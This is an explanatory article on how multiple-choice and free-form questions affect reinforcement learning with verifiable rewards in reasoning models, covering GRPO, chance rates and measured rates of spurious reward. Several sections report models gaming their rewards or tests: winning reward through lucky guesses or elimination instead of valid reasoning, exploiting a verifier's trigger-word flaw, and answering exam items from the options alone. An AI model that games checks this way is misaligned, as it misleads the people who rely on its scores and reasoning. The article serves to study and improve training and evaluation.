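# Multiple-Choice and Free-Form Questions in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Models

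## What is the difference between multiple-choice and free-form training questions?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it gives a final answer. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A multiple-choice question gives the model a fixed list of options to pick from, at least one of them correct, while a free-form question gives no options, so the model has to produce the answer itself. Papers also call free-form questions "open-ended" or "OpenQA".

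The question format matters because the score usually depends only on the final answer. A model given four possible answers can pick the right one without solving the problem. Many dataset builders therefore remove multiple-choice questions from their training sets or rewrite them as free-form questions, while others keep them or write more.

### From answer to reward

The training method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open language models. RLVR adapts an older method in which a second neural network learns from human preferences how to score responses. It replaces that network with a checking function.

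In each round of training, the policy (the model in training, seen as a distribution over the responses it might write) receives a question and samples several complete responses, or rollouts, each containing some reasoning and a final answer. A verifier, usually a short program and sometimes another model, extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Training then updates the model's weights to make the rewarded rollouts more probable and the unrewarded ones less probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese model that made the method popular, describes a reward for reasoning tasks that depends only on whether the final answer is correct and whether the response follows the required layout, so the model can reason in any way that leads to the answer.

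How far each rollout's probability moves depends on the learning algorithm. Most of the work on answer formats uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Take a question with G rollouts, and write μ for the mean of their rewards and σ for the standard deviation. GRPO assigns rollout i, with reward rᵢ, an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

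Subtracting the group's mean scores each attempt relative to the others at the same question. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary, makes a success count for more when successes are rare. DeepSeek-R1's training used 16 rollouts per question. If 4 of the 16 are right, the mean reward is 0.25, each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one has about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is almost +4. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. Two other terms in the algorithm limit how far a single update can move the policy and keep it near a reference model. *SpeCal* (November 2026) still uses this advantage formula as its base.

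In the standard form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout shares the same advantage, so the update reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. It reinforces a faulty derivation that happens to end on the right answer as strongly as a sound one, which is why researchers call this reward "spurious".

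### Options and the chance rate

A multiple-choice question consists of a stem, which is the text of the question without its options, and the options themselves. Normally one option is correct, and the wrong ones are called distractors. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) treat a response as a chain of reasoning and a selected option. They define the reward as 1 if the selected option is correct, regardless of the reasoning.

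The chance rate is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 1/k for k options with one correct: 50% for two options, 25% for four and 10% for ten. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, so the chance that at least one guess is correct is much higher. With sixteen blind guesses, it is about 99% for four options and 81% for ten. So even when the policy can't work out the answer, the group usually contains a rewarded rollout for GRPO to reinforce. On a free-form question with a hard-to-guess answer, the same policy would get sixteen zeros and no update.

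Guessing also raises multiple-choice scores. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a model that can answer a share p of the questions without seeing the options and picks an option at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy with k options is p + (1 − p)/k. A model that knows 40% of the answers would therefore score 50% on average on a six-option test, and anything above that would have to come from something better than blind guessing.

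The two formats sit on a scale, and the number of possible answers is the natural way to order it.

| Answer format | Possible answers | Chance rate | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 2 | 50% | Match one word |
| Four options | 4 | 25% | Match one letter |
| Ten options | 10 | 10% | Match one letter |
| Integer from 0 to 999 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Compare numbers |
| Short text | Very many | Near zero | Match accepted wordings |
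| Long text | Effectively unlimited | Near zero | Another model as judge |

Most multiple-choice data is near the top of this table. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) includes a review of benchmark datasets, in which multiple choice was the most frequent question type and questions commonly had three to five options.

What matters in training is how many answers seem plausible to the model being trained, and the printed number of options is a rough guide to that. A free-form question about how many distinct real roots a cubic equation has can only have the answer 1, 2 or 3, which makes it easier to guess than a typical exam item with four options. Conversely, Liu and colleagues turn some multiple-choice questions into lists of statements, each of which the model must label true or false. Five statements can be labeled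 in 32 ways, so a random guess has about a 3% chance of being right. But a model that works out that exactly one statement is true has only five possibilities left, which raises its chance to 20%.

### One question in two formats

Liu and colleagues give an example from engineering thermodynamics. An ideal refrigeration cycle uses refrigerant-134a, with the condenser at 800 kPa and the evaporator at a stated temperature. The task is to find the coefficient of performance (COP), which is the heat removed per unit of work put in, and the power required to service a cooling load of 150 kW. The multiple-choice version lists three options:

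| Option | COP | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.07 | 31.8 |
| B | 4.97 | 33.8 |
| C | 4.87 | 30.8 |

The free-form version has the same stem, plus an instruction to give the COP and then the power in kilowatts, separated by a comma. Its reference answer is "4.87, 30.8".

In the multiple-choice version, the verifier only has to find the letter C. In *KAT-V1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, the verifier for science questions just extracts the first letter of the submitted option and compares it with the key, giving a score of one or zero. In the free-form version, the verifier has to pick out two numbers, in the right order and the right units, and compare both with the reference, again without checking the thermodynamics used to reach them.

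The intended solution is the same in both versions. A student looks up the energy content of the refrigerant at several points in the cycle, computes the COP from those values, and divides 150 by it to get the power. The multiple-choice version can also be solved by elimination, which means rejecting options instead of working out the answer from the stem. Since the COP is defined as the cooling load divided by the power, a student can divide 150 by each listed power and compare the result with the COP printed beside it. The results are 4.72 for A, 4.44 for B and 4.87 for C, and only C matches. This requires no knowledge of refrigerant-134a, but a letter match rewards it in full. In the free-form version, the definition gives the power only after the student has worked out the COP.

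Free-form answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice ones because the same answer can be written in different ways. A multiple-choice grader only has to compare letters, whereas a naive free-form grader may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers in mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but they recognize only 86% to 93% of correct ones on average. On general-science questions, the figure falls to between 35% and 58%. One audit in their survey tested four configurations of widely used math verifiers on mathematically identical rewrites of the reference answer. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. The typical error of a free-form reward is therefore to reject a correct answer, rather than to credit reasoning that doesn't deserve it, as multiple-choice rewards are prone to do.

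Dataset builders manage this by keeping free-form answers short. In *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) assembled training data from many subjects and discarded free-form questions with reference answers longer than ten words, because a rule could not grade them reliably. Multiple-choice questions caused the same difficulty when the model had to write out the option's text as well as its letter, because exact matching penalized small changes of wording even if the choice was correct. Training with the letter alone gave an average accuracy of 54.5% across their benchmarks, compared with 53.3% with letter and text, a small difference that came only from changing what the verifier had to match.

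### Why multiple-choice questions are common in training data

Exams are the obvious source of multiple-choice training questions. Schools, universities and professional bodies have written such questions for decades, with answer keys, in subjects where free-form answers would be hard for a program to grade. Guo and colleagues, for example, train on a dataset from medical exams. Many math problems end in a number that a program can check, and code can be run against tests, but few answers in biology or law can be checked in either way. When a question lists options, a program can grade the answer in almost any subject by comparing the chosen letter with the key.

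The developers of DeepSeek-R1 used about 80,000 reasoning prompts for reinforcement learning, and the question format depended on the subject. The 26,000 mathematics problems required a number, an expression or an equation as the answer. The developers left out proofs because they were too difficult to check. All 22,000 questions on science and related subjects were multiple choice, with four to eight options each. The developers also used multiple choice for the logic puzzles and brain teasers they collected from the web, saying this made assessment objective and consistent.

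Language models have since made it easy to write multiple-choice questions in large numbers. Akter and colleagues started with 588,645 questions, about half of which (292,772) were multiple choice. About 100,000 of these came from the training portion of MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. Language models wrote the other 193,000, some from lists of topics and some from textbooks.

The share of multiple-choice questions can be higher in visual reasoning, where the model answers questions about an image. There are many ways to describe a picture, and a list of options fixes the wording in advance. Several older datasets, including ScienceQA and Geometry3K, contain only multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues report that multiple-choice questions make up 43% of the training data for Mixed-R1, 45% for VL-Rethinker and 80% for R1-OneVision, three more recent visual reasoning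 projects.

### The reward and the resulting model

Whether the multiple-choice format corrupts the reward is a separate question from whether it changes the model that training produces.

Matching the letter rarely misjudges whether the final answer is correct. But if the reward is meant to identify valid reasoning, every correct answer that rests on flawed steps is a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi observe. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by reading rollouts, without further training. To learn how the question format affects the model, they have to train it, preferably on the same questions in both formats, and then test it on something else.

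A model can still improve when many of its training rewards are wrong. One experiment that Gupta and Joshi review flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers received 1 and right answers 0. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. In another experiment, the verifier wrongly accepted responses that contained the trigger "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. Blind guessing among options looks more like the harmless noise in the first experiment, because a policy can't learn to be lucky. Elimination, however, is a skill that a policy could improve, just as it can learn to write a trigger word.

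Question format can also change how a model reasons, for reasons that have little to do with wrongly awarded rewards. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) reports an experiment that converted free-form mathematics problems into multiple-choice ones, so that only the format differed. After RLVR on one version or the other, the format of the training questions influenced the models' reasoning strategies more than whether the questions covered mathematics or general knowledge.

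## How can wrong reasoning earn reward when options are given?

A policy that reasons badly on a free-form question usually gives a wrong answer and scores zero. On a multiple-choice question, it chooses from only a few options, so it may still pick the correct one and earn the reward. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports on a medical reasoning model whose developers used only multiple-choice questions for GRPO. They found that complex medical problems often have simple, guessable answers in this format, and thought the model could learn to produce correct answers without necessarily mastering the clinical logic behind them.

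### Splitting the reward by the quality of the reasoning

Guo and colleagues make the problem precise by sorting chains of reasoning into valid and invalid ones. Write c for the chain, C₊ and C₋ for the valid and invalid sets, a for the option the model selects, o* for the correct option and r for the reward. The probability of a reward is then

$$\Pr[r=1] = \Pr[a=o^*\mid c\in C_+]\,\Pr[c\in C_+] + \Pr[a=o^*\mid c\in C_-]\,\Pr[c\in C_-]$$

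The product that ends in Pr[c ∈ C₋] is the spurious reward, which is the probability that the model reasons wrongly but still picks the correct option. Valid reasoning can also go unrewarded, for example when the model works out the answer but writes the wrong letter. This is harmless because developers want a formatting mistake to score zero.

Guo and colleagues then model how often invalid reasoning hits the correct option:

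$$\Pr[a=o^*\mid c\in C_-] = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here n is the number of options, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of random guessing in the model's choice. The quantity s, also between 0 and 1, is the model's systematic preference for the correct option despite its flawed reasoning. It is higher when the distractors are more obviously wrong. The formula gives the chance rate when λ is 1 and s when λ is 0.

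Suppose a question has four options, λ is 0.5 and s is 0.7. Invalid reasoning then selects the correct option 47.5% of the time. Increasing the number of options to ten lowers this only to 40% if s stays the same, because extra options reduce only the contribution from guessing. Keeping four options but using better distractors, so that s drops to 0.3, lowers it to 27.5%. If the distractors match the mistakes that flawed reasoning tends to produce, s can even fall below 1/n, which makes invalid reasoning less likely than a blind guess to select the correct option.

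Neither λ nor s can be observed directly. A model that rules out two wrong options out of four and guesses between the other two is right half the time, which fits λ = 0 and s = 0.5 as well as λ = 2/3 and s = 1. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting the effect of changing the options than for measuring a particular model.

### Lucky guesses under GRPO

A policy that cannot solve a four-option question can still earn reward by guessing. If it samples eight rollouts, the number Guo and colleagues use, and each contains some reasoning and ends in a guess, two will be right on average. When exactly two are right, each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the six incorrect ones has −0.58, so training reinforces whatever wrong reasoning preceded the correct guesses. In the free-form version, all eight rollouts score zero and there is no update.

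A rollout that admitted ignorance would also have scored zero, so guessing costs the policy nothing.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, object to the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes. This weight is usually desirable on a free-form problem, where a rare success probably comes from good reasoning, but on a multiple-choice question the success may just be luck. If only one of the eight guesses had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, even though guessing gets more than one right on average.

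If a model guesses blindly eight times on a question with k options, the probability that the group contains both right and wrong answers, and so produces an update, is 1 − (1/k)⁸ − (1 − 1/k)⁸.

| Options | Average lucky hits in 8 rollouts | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 99% |
| 4 | 2 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 57% |

Even with ten options, more than half of the questions that the policy can't solve at all still produce an update.

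On most real questions, the chance p that the policy reasons its way to the answer is somewhere between 0 and 1. If it guesses blindly among k options the rest of the time, its chance of being correct is p + (1 − p)/k. Wang and colleagues apply this formula to a single question, and Liu and colleagues apply it to a whole test. If p is 10%, reasoning accounts for only 31% of the correct rollouts on a four-option question, and luck accounts for the rest. With ten options, reasoning accounts for 53%. If p is 60%, reasoning accounts for 86% even with four options. Blind guessing is therefore mostly a problem on hard questions, and it shrinks as the policy improves.

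Wrong reasoning can also reach the correct answer to a free-form question by luck, but the chance is much lower than when options are given. Wang and colleagues classify 56% of the problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, as having answers from a bounded set. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems. The chance of guessing correctly is 4.8% when the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10, as in about a quarter of the collection, and 1% or less for most of the other bounded answers.

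Wang and colleagues gave every correct rollout the same weight, however rare it was, so that GRPO would not give extra weight to answers that were correct by luck. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on MATH. It scored 35.4% on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, compared with 29.5% under ordinary GRPO, but only 53.6% on free-form MATH problems, compared with 56.6%. These results fit their explanation but don't confirm it, because the training questions had no options and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that still gives rare successes more weight, reached 36.2% on AQuA.

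### Why luck is noise and elimination is bias

When a model guesses blindly, its answer is independent of the reasoning before it. Any phrase or line of argument is then equally common among right and wrong responses, and because the advantages within a group sum to zero, the expected effect of training on it is also zero. On a single question, training does reinforce the two lucky derivations. Across thousands of questions, these updates are unrelated and mostly cancel, leaving noise that slows learning.

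Repeated training on the same question is an exception, because the lucky rollouts all end on the same option and each pass makes that option more likely. After enough passes, the policy gives the correct answer, whether it has learned the underlying fact or only the letter.

Elimination is different because the policy can reuse it on the next question. Suppose a policy tries to solve a four-option question from the stem in half of its rollouts and succeeds 40% of the time, choosing a wrong option whenever it fails. In the other half, it rules out two options and guesses between the remaining two, which succeeds 50% of the time. The overall mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.5. In a large group, the attempts at solving then have an average advantage of −0.1 and the eliminations +0.1. On average, training moves the policy toward elimination, and the updates add up across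 questions of this kind because they point the same way.

Without the options, elimination is impossible and a blind guess is almost never right. The mean reward is then 0.2, and attempts to solve the problem have an average advantage of +0.5, while guesses average −0.5. The policy is equally able to solve the problem in both cases, but the direction of the update reverses.

This seems to conflict with a theorem by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Let α be the probability of a correct answer after valid reasoning, β the probability after invalid reasoning, and v the share of rollouts with valid reasoning. For large groups, the expected advantages are

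$$E[A\mid \text{valid}] = \frac{(1-v)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A\mid \text{invalid}] = \frac{-v(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, GRPO favors valid reasoning. If no rollout is valid, v is zero and invalid reasoning gets no push on average, as with the lucky guesses. If β were larger than α, both signs would flip.

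In the elimination example, a completed valid derivation leads to the right letter almost every time and elimination only half the time, so α is larger than β. But the policy can't ensure a valid derivation just by choosing to attempt one. It chooses an approach early in a response, and that choice depends on how often the approach leads to the right letter, which is 40% for solving and 50% for eliminating. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified mathematical model of RLVR, where training reinforces an intermediate decision only insofar as it raises the chance of eventually passing the check. When the correct steps lack this advantage, the policy can settle on an inferior strategy even though it is capable of the right one, and the outcome can depend on how good the model was before training.

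In the same groups, a successful derivation has an advantage of +1.1 and a failed one −0.9, so the policy learns to solve problems better. If its success rate passes 50% while it still attempts solutions often enough, the preference reverses in favor of solving. A stronger starting model may already be above 50% when training begins.

In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, the policy appears to have come to rely on eliminating options. They reduced questions to two options, the correct answer and the weakest distractor. During training, the share of questions that the policy got right in every rollout rose quickly, and its responses became shorter. With strong distractors, responses stayed longer and fewer questions had all their rollouts correct. But easier questions also need less reasoning, so shorter responses alone don't prove that the policy was eliminating options.

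The reasoning may also have little to do with the chosen option. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that GRPO can cause this mismatch on multiple-choice questions about images and video. Its test reorders the options and gives the model its own reasoning again. If the reasoning supports an answer, the model should pick that answer again wherever it appears in the list.

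### When the options correct the reasoning

A list of options can also improve honest work. If a student computes a value that isn't on the list, the student knows there is a mistake and can look for it. On a free-form question, there is no list to show that the same value is wrong.

This can change which strategy earns more reward. In the earlier example, 60% of the attempts at solving fail. Suppose that half of these failures produce a value that isn't on the list, and that the policy then starts over and again succeeds 40% of the time. Its total success rate rises from 40% to 52%, just above the 50% for elimination. The extra rewards are legitimate because they come from valid reasoning. However, a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct solution, so a policy that responded to the missing value by eliminating two options and guessing would do better still, at 55%.

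A model can tell it has made a mistake when its answer is missing from the options. Distractors that match common mistakes remove this warning, but a model that picks one scores zero. Guo and colleagues consider this a reason to keep expert-written options, which can expose a model's misconceptions by offering them as answers. When distractors have arbitrary values, the model gets the warning more often, but it can also rule out the distractors more easily.

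### Measured rates of spurious reward

Measuring spurious rewards directly requires judging the reasoning as well as the answer. Guo and colleagues pooled responses sampled from two small open models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judged whether each answer was correct, whether the reasoning was correct, and whether a correct answer came from flawed reasoning. People then checked these judgments.

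| Change to the questions | Dataset | Annotated response pairs | Spurious rate before | Spurious rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 options | MMLU-Pro | 400 | 24.1% | 9.5% |
| Stronger distractors | MedQA | 200 | 26.0% | 11.0% |

MMLU-Pro contains exam-style questions with up to ten options, and MedQA contains medical exam questions, here with four options. Both reductions are much larger than the sampling error, but they can't show which of the two changes works better because the datasets differ.

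The MMLU-Pro result suggests that blind guessing explains only part of the spurious rewards. Going from two to ten options cuts the chance rate by a factor of five, but the spurious rate fell by a factor of only 2.5. If only the number of options had changed in Guo and colleagues' formula, guessing would account for about three-quarters of the spurious rewards with two options and under 40% with ten, and the systematic preference s would account for the rest. This estimate is rough because adding eight distractors probably lowers s as well and may change how the models reason.

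The MedQA questions had four options both before and after the distractors were made stronger, so the chance rate stayed at 25%. Under the formula, the improvement therefore comes mainly from a lower s. The stronger distractors were options that the model tended to choose when it made mistakes.

Flawed reasoning also earns reward at a substantial rate in free-form mathematics. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B judge the reasoning of three models on competition problems, and it found flaws in 20% to 40% of the correct rollouts. Guo and colleagues' figure of 9.5% for ten-option questions is a share of all responses. If about half of those responses were correct, it would be 19% of the correct ones, close to the bottom of the *FAPO* range. The judges and their standards also differ. Ding and colleagues note that many models are too critical as judges and object to things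 like an unsimplified fraction.

Ding and colleagues also tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B through training. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its rollouts with correct answers still had flawed reasoning. When they penalized these rollouts as if the answers were wrong, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better on AIME 2024, a math competition test. They interpret this to mean that flawed successes help the model while it can't yet produce a full solution, but hinder it afterwards.

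Another way to find guesses is to rerun the end of a response. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) keeps the first 90% of a correct rollout and has the model finish it again several times. For short correct rollouts on hard math problems, as few as 74% of the new endings were correct on average. The first 90% did not always determine the answer, so some of the original rewards were probably for guesses. These problems were free-form, but the same procedure would be easy to apply to multiple-choice ones.

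### What theory predicts about false positives

Since spurious rewards are a kind of false positive, theories of verifier error apply to them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze GRPO with a verifier that makes mistakes at fixed rates. They define J as the probability of rewarding a good response minus the probability of rewarding a bad one. In their model, the share b of bad responses to a question changes over time as

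$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, bad responses die out, and errors only slow this down. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, bad responses take over. The equation also has no movement at b = 1, because a policy that never produces a good response has nothing to amplify. In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks, accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of J, as predicted.

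For multiple-choice questions, J equals Wen and colleagues' α − β. If valid reasoning always earns the reward and invalid reasoning ends in a blind guess, J is 0.5 with two options, 0.75 with four and 0.9 with ten. The theory therefore predicts that valid reasoning prevails over invalid reasoning in all three cases, provided the policy sometimes produces it. Late in training, the time needed to push bad responses below a given level is proportional to 1/√J. Compared with a perfect reward, this takes about 41% longer with two options, 15% longer with four and 5% longer with ten.

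Experiments generally support this account, with some exceptions. Gupta and Joshi cite results from Rad and colleagues in which, at J = 0.3, accuracy was 14.6% when most errors were false positives and 16.0% when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8% without errors. Lucky guesses are false positives, so they may lower accuracy somewhat more than J alone implies. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

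Results from Qwen models also need some caution. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a math benchmark, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Researchers in this debate also use the term "spurious rewards", but they mean rewards unrelated to correctness, not rewards for correct answers with bad reasoning.

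Rad and colleagues' model assumes that whether a bad response gets a reward doesn't depend on anything else about the response, a limitation that matters more for elimination. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. They trained two small models on long sums of decimal numbers, with a verifier whose errors they controlled. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, the models learned to be approximately right. By about step 50 almost every rollout earned a reward, and progress stalled well short of what training with an error-free verifier achieved.

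Whether training stalls or collapses depends largely on how common the rewarded behavior is at the start and on what Egashira and colleagues call its conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses with the behavior would have under a perfect verifier. Common behaviors with a positive value made training stall, because they were associated with correct work, while those with a negative value made it collapse. A low error rate at the start did not protect training. Results got worse when the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing them on only one side of the correct answer.

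Their task had no options, so applying this to elimination is an extrapolation. A model that computes an answer and uses the options to check it resembles the plateau case, where little is left to learn from once the options supply most of the reward. A model that skips the computation resembles the collapse case, at least if the aim is valid reasoning. How often elimination earns reward should also matter. Gupta and Joshi note that when a trigger in these experiments led to a false reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it.

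*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose existing tests accepted some incorrect code. The share of false positives did not grow during training in any of the three model families, and it declined slightly in one. Nearly half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. However, a model can't see where the tests are weak, whereas it can see weak distractors in a multiple-choice question.

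Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a theory for exploitable errors the largest gap in this research. Rad and colleagues' equation gives a rate at which blind guessing should slow learning, but there is no comparable equation for how quickly a policy would learn to answer by elimination, or for how strong the distractors must be to prevent it.

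## What do reasoning models do with the options they can see?

Reasoning models usually score much higher when they can see the options while they reason. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown compared several ways of asking the same questions. The version presented at ICML 2026 covers 27 language models and 15 benchmarks. It attributes the higher scores to the models working backward from the options, eliminating unlikely ones and picking up on patterns among them.

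The studies tested models that had already been trained, on data mixtures that differed between developers. The results can show what trained models do with options, but not whether multiple-choice training caused that behavior.

### Reasoning before or after the options appear

Raman and colleagues varied what the model saw and when it saw it.

| What the model sees | When it reasons | How it answers |
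|---|---|---|
| Question and options together | With the options in view | Letter |
| Question only | Without options | Free text |
| Question first, options later | Before the options appear | Letter |
| Options only | Without the question | Letter |

They first removed questions that make no sense without their options, such as those containing "which of the following". They also turned free-form benchmarks into multiple-choice ones, mostly using other models' wrong answers as distractors.

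Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could see the options than when they answered in free text, and the gap was larger for reasoning models. (An earlier version of the paper reported a gap of 20 to 30 points.) Blind guessing explains only a small part of this. A model that gets 60% in free text would reach 70% on four-option questions by guessing on the rest, and nearly every model scored higher than this calculation predicts.

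Some of the gap may come from grading, because the rules used to mark free-text answers reject some correct ones. Showing the options only after the model has finished reasoning avoids this problem, since the model still answers with a letter. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance as long as the model did all its reasoning before seeing the options.

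To measure how much a model gains from combining the question with the options, they calculate

$$E = (A_{\text{together}} - A_{\text{options}}) - \left(A_{\text{separate}} - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Here A_together is accuracy when the model sees the question and options together, and A_options is accuracy when it sees only the options. A_separate is the share of questions that the model gets right either in free text or by reasoning first and choosing a letter later. Suppose a model scores 90%, 38% and 70% on these measures with four options. Adding the question raises accuracy by 52 points over the options alone, and A_separate is 45 points above the 25% expected by chance, so E is the difference, 7 points. All but one of the models in this comparison had a positive E. The Qwen3 reasoning models, which can switch off their reasoning for the final choice, had a larger E than any non-reasoning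 model.

The three reasoning models that gained most from seeing the options each had fewer than 14 billion parameters. This is partly a ceiling effect, because nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options. A stronger model could therefore improve mainly on the free-text version, where OpenAI's o3 reached 77%.

More recent models also depend on the options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 2,576 medical exam questions with and without options. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points. The two models specialized for medicine lost the most. The researchers kept every question, including any that make no sense without their options, so these drops probably overstate how much the options help.

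Options can also lower a reasoning model's accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on HiToM, a set of puzzles about what characters believe about one another's beliefs. Reasoning models improved substantially when the options were removed, whereas Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. When given options, the reasoning models often stopped tracking the story step by step and looked for reasons to support one option or another.

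### Answering without the question

A more extreme test hides the question and shows only the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave this test to twelve models on three benchmarks, from grade-school science to graduate-level exams. Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, the grade-school science test, where random guessing would give about 25%.

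Extended reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was hidden. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer barely helped. Raman and colleagues found a sharper divide between reasoning and non-reasoning models, as their weakest reasoning model did better from options alone than their strongest non-reasoning model. However, Balepur and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, while Raman and colleagues compared different models, so their reasoning models may have done better because they knew more or had learned more about how exam questions look.

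Results from a Ukrainian exam for judges support the same conclusion. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 four-option questions and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the question, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored close to chance. Removing the questions that one model can guess therefore doesn't prevent a stronger model from guessing many of the rest.

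One of the exam questions asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". A model that knows the civil code can recognize the statutory phrase without reading the question. Ovcharov found no such effect on a set of Swiss law questions whose options, such as "i and iii", only referred to statements in the question text. With that text hidden, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored 22.8%.

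Models might also remember the questions from training. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked models to reconstruct hidden medical questions from their options, and the strongest model succeeded on about a quarter. It may have remembered those questions, but it could also have inferred them from distinctive options. Ovcharov tested memory more directly by hiding a distractor and asking for its exact wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6% of the cases tested, but when it answered without seeing the question, it did no better on those items than on others. Memory therefore doesn't seem to explain its success at answering without the question.

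### What the models' reasoning looks like

Balepur and colleagues read 180 responses that three models wrote without seeing the question, and sorted them by strategy. Written reasoning may not match the process that produces an answer, so they ran some checks first. In one, GPT-5 read a model's reasoning and correctly identified the option it had chosen more than 90% of the time. They treat the responses as informative but not conclusive.

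One common strategy was to eliminate options. Given a set of food chains without the question, a model rejected some because spiders eat insects, not grass, and rabbits eat plants, not mice. In other responses, the model guessed the question and then answered it. On ARC, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original in 83% of the cases where the final answer was correct, but in only 9% of those where it was wrong.

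Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models gain from ruling out wrong options. They combined the options from several questions about the same passage into one shared list. A model that recognizes the right answer should still find it, but a model that relied on rejecting three weak distractors has many more plausible options to reject. On QuALITY, a reading test, five questions shared twenty options. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 points and two of the weaker models lost 24. When the added options came from unrelated questions, no text model did worse than on ordinary multiple choice, so the length of the list did not cause the drop. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting where possible, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length.

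Comparing options with one another also helps a model choose between them. Liu and colleagues remove this help by having models mark each statement in a list as true or false. In 72% of the lists GPT-5 got wrong, it had marked more than one statement as true. For the other models they tested, the figure ranged from 63% to 86%. A model may find several options acceptable in isolation and still pick the best one when it has to choose.

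Working backward means testing the options against the conditions in the question, a tactic that Raman and colleagues call "plug-and-chug". If the question asks for a root of x³ − 2x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, a model can substitute each number and stop at 3 without factoring the polynomial. A cruder version is to work out an answer, find that it isn't listed and choose the nearest option. Choosing the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, but the share was much higher for some other models, including 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

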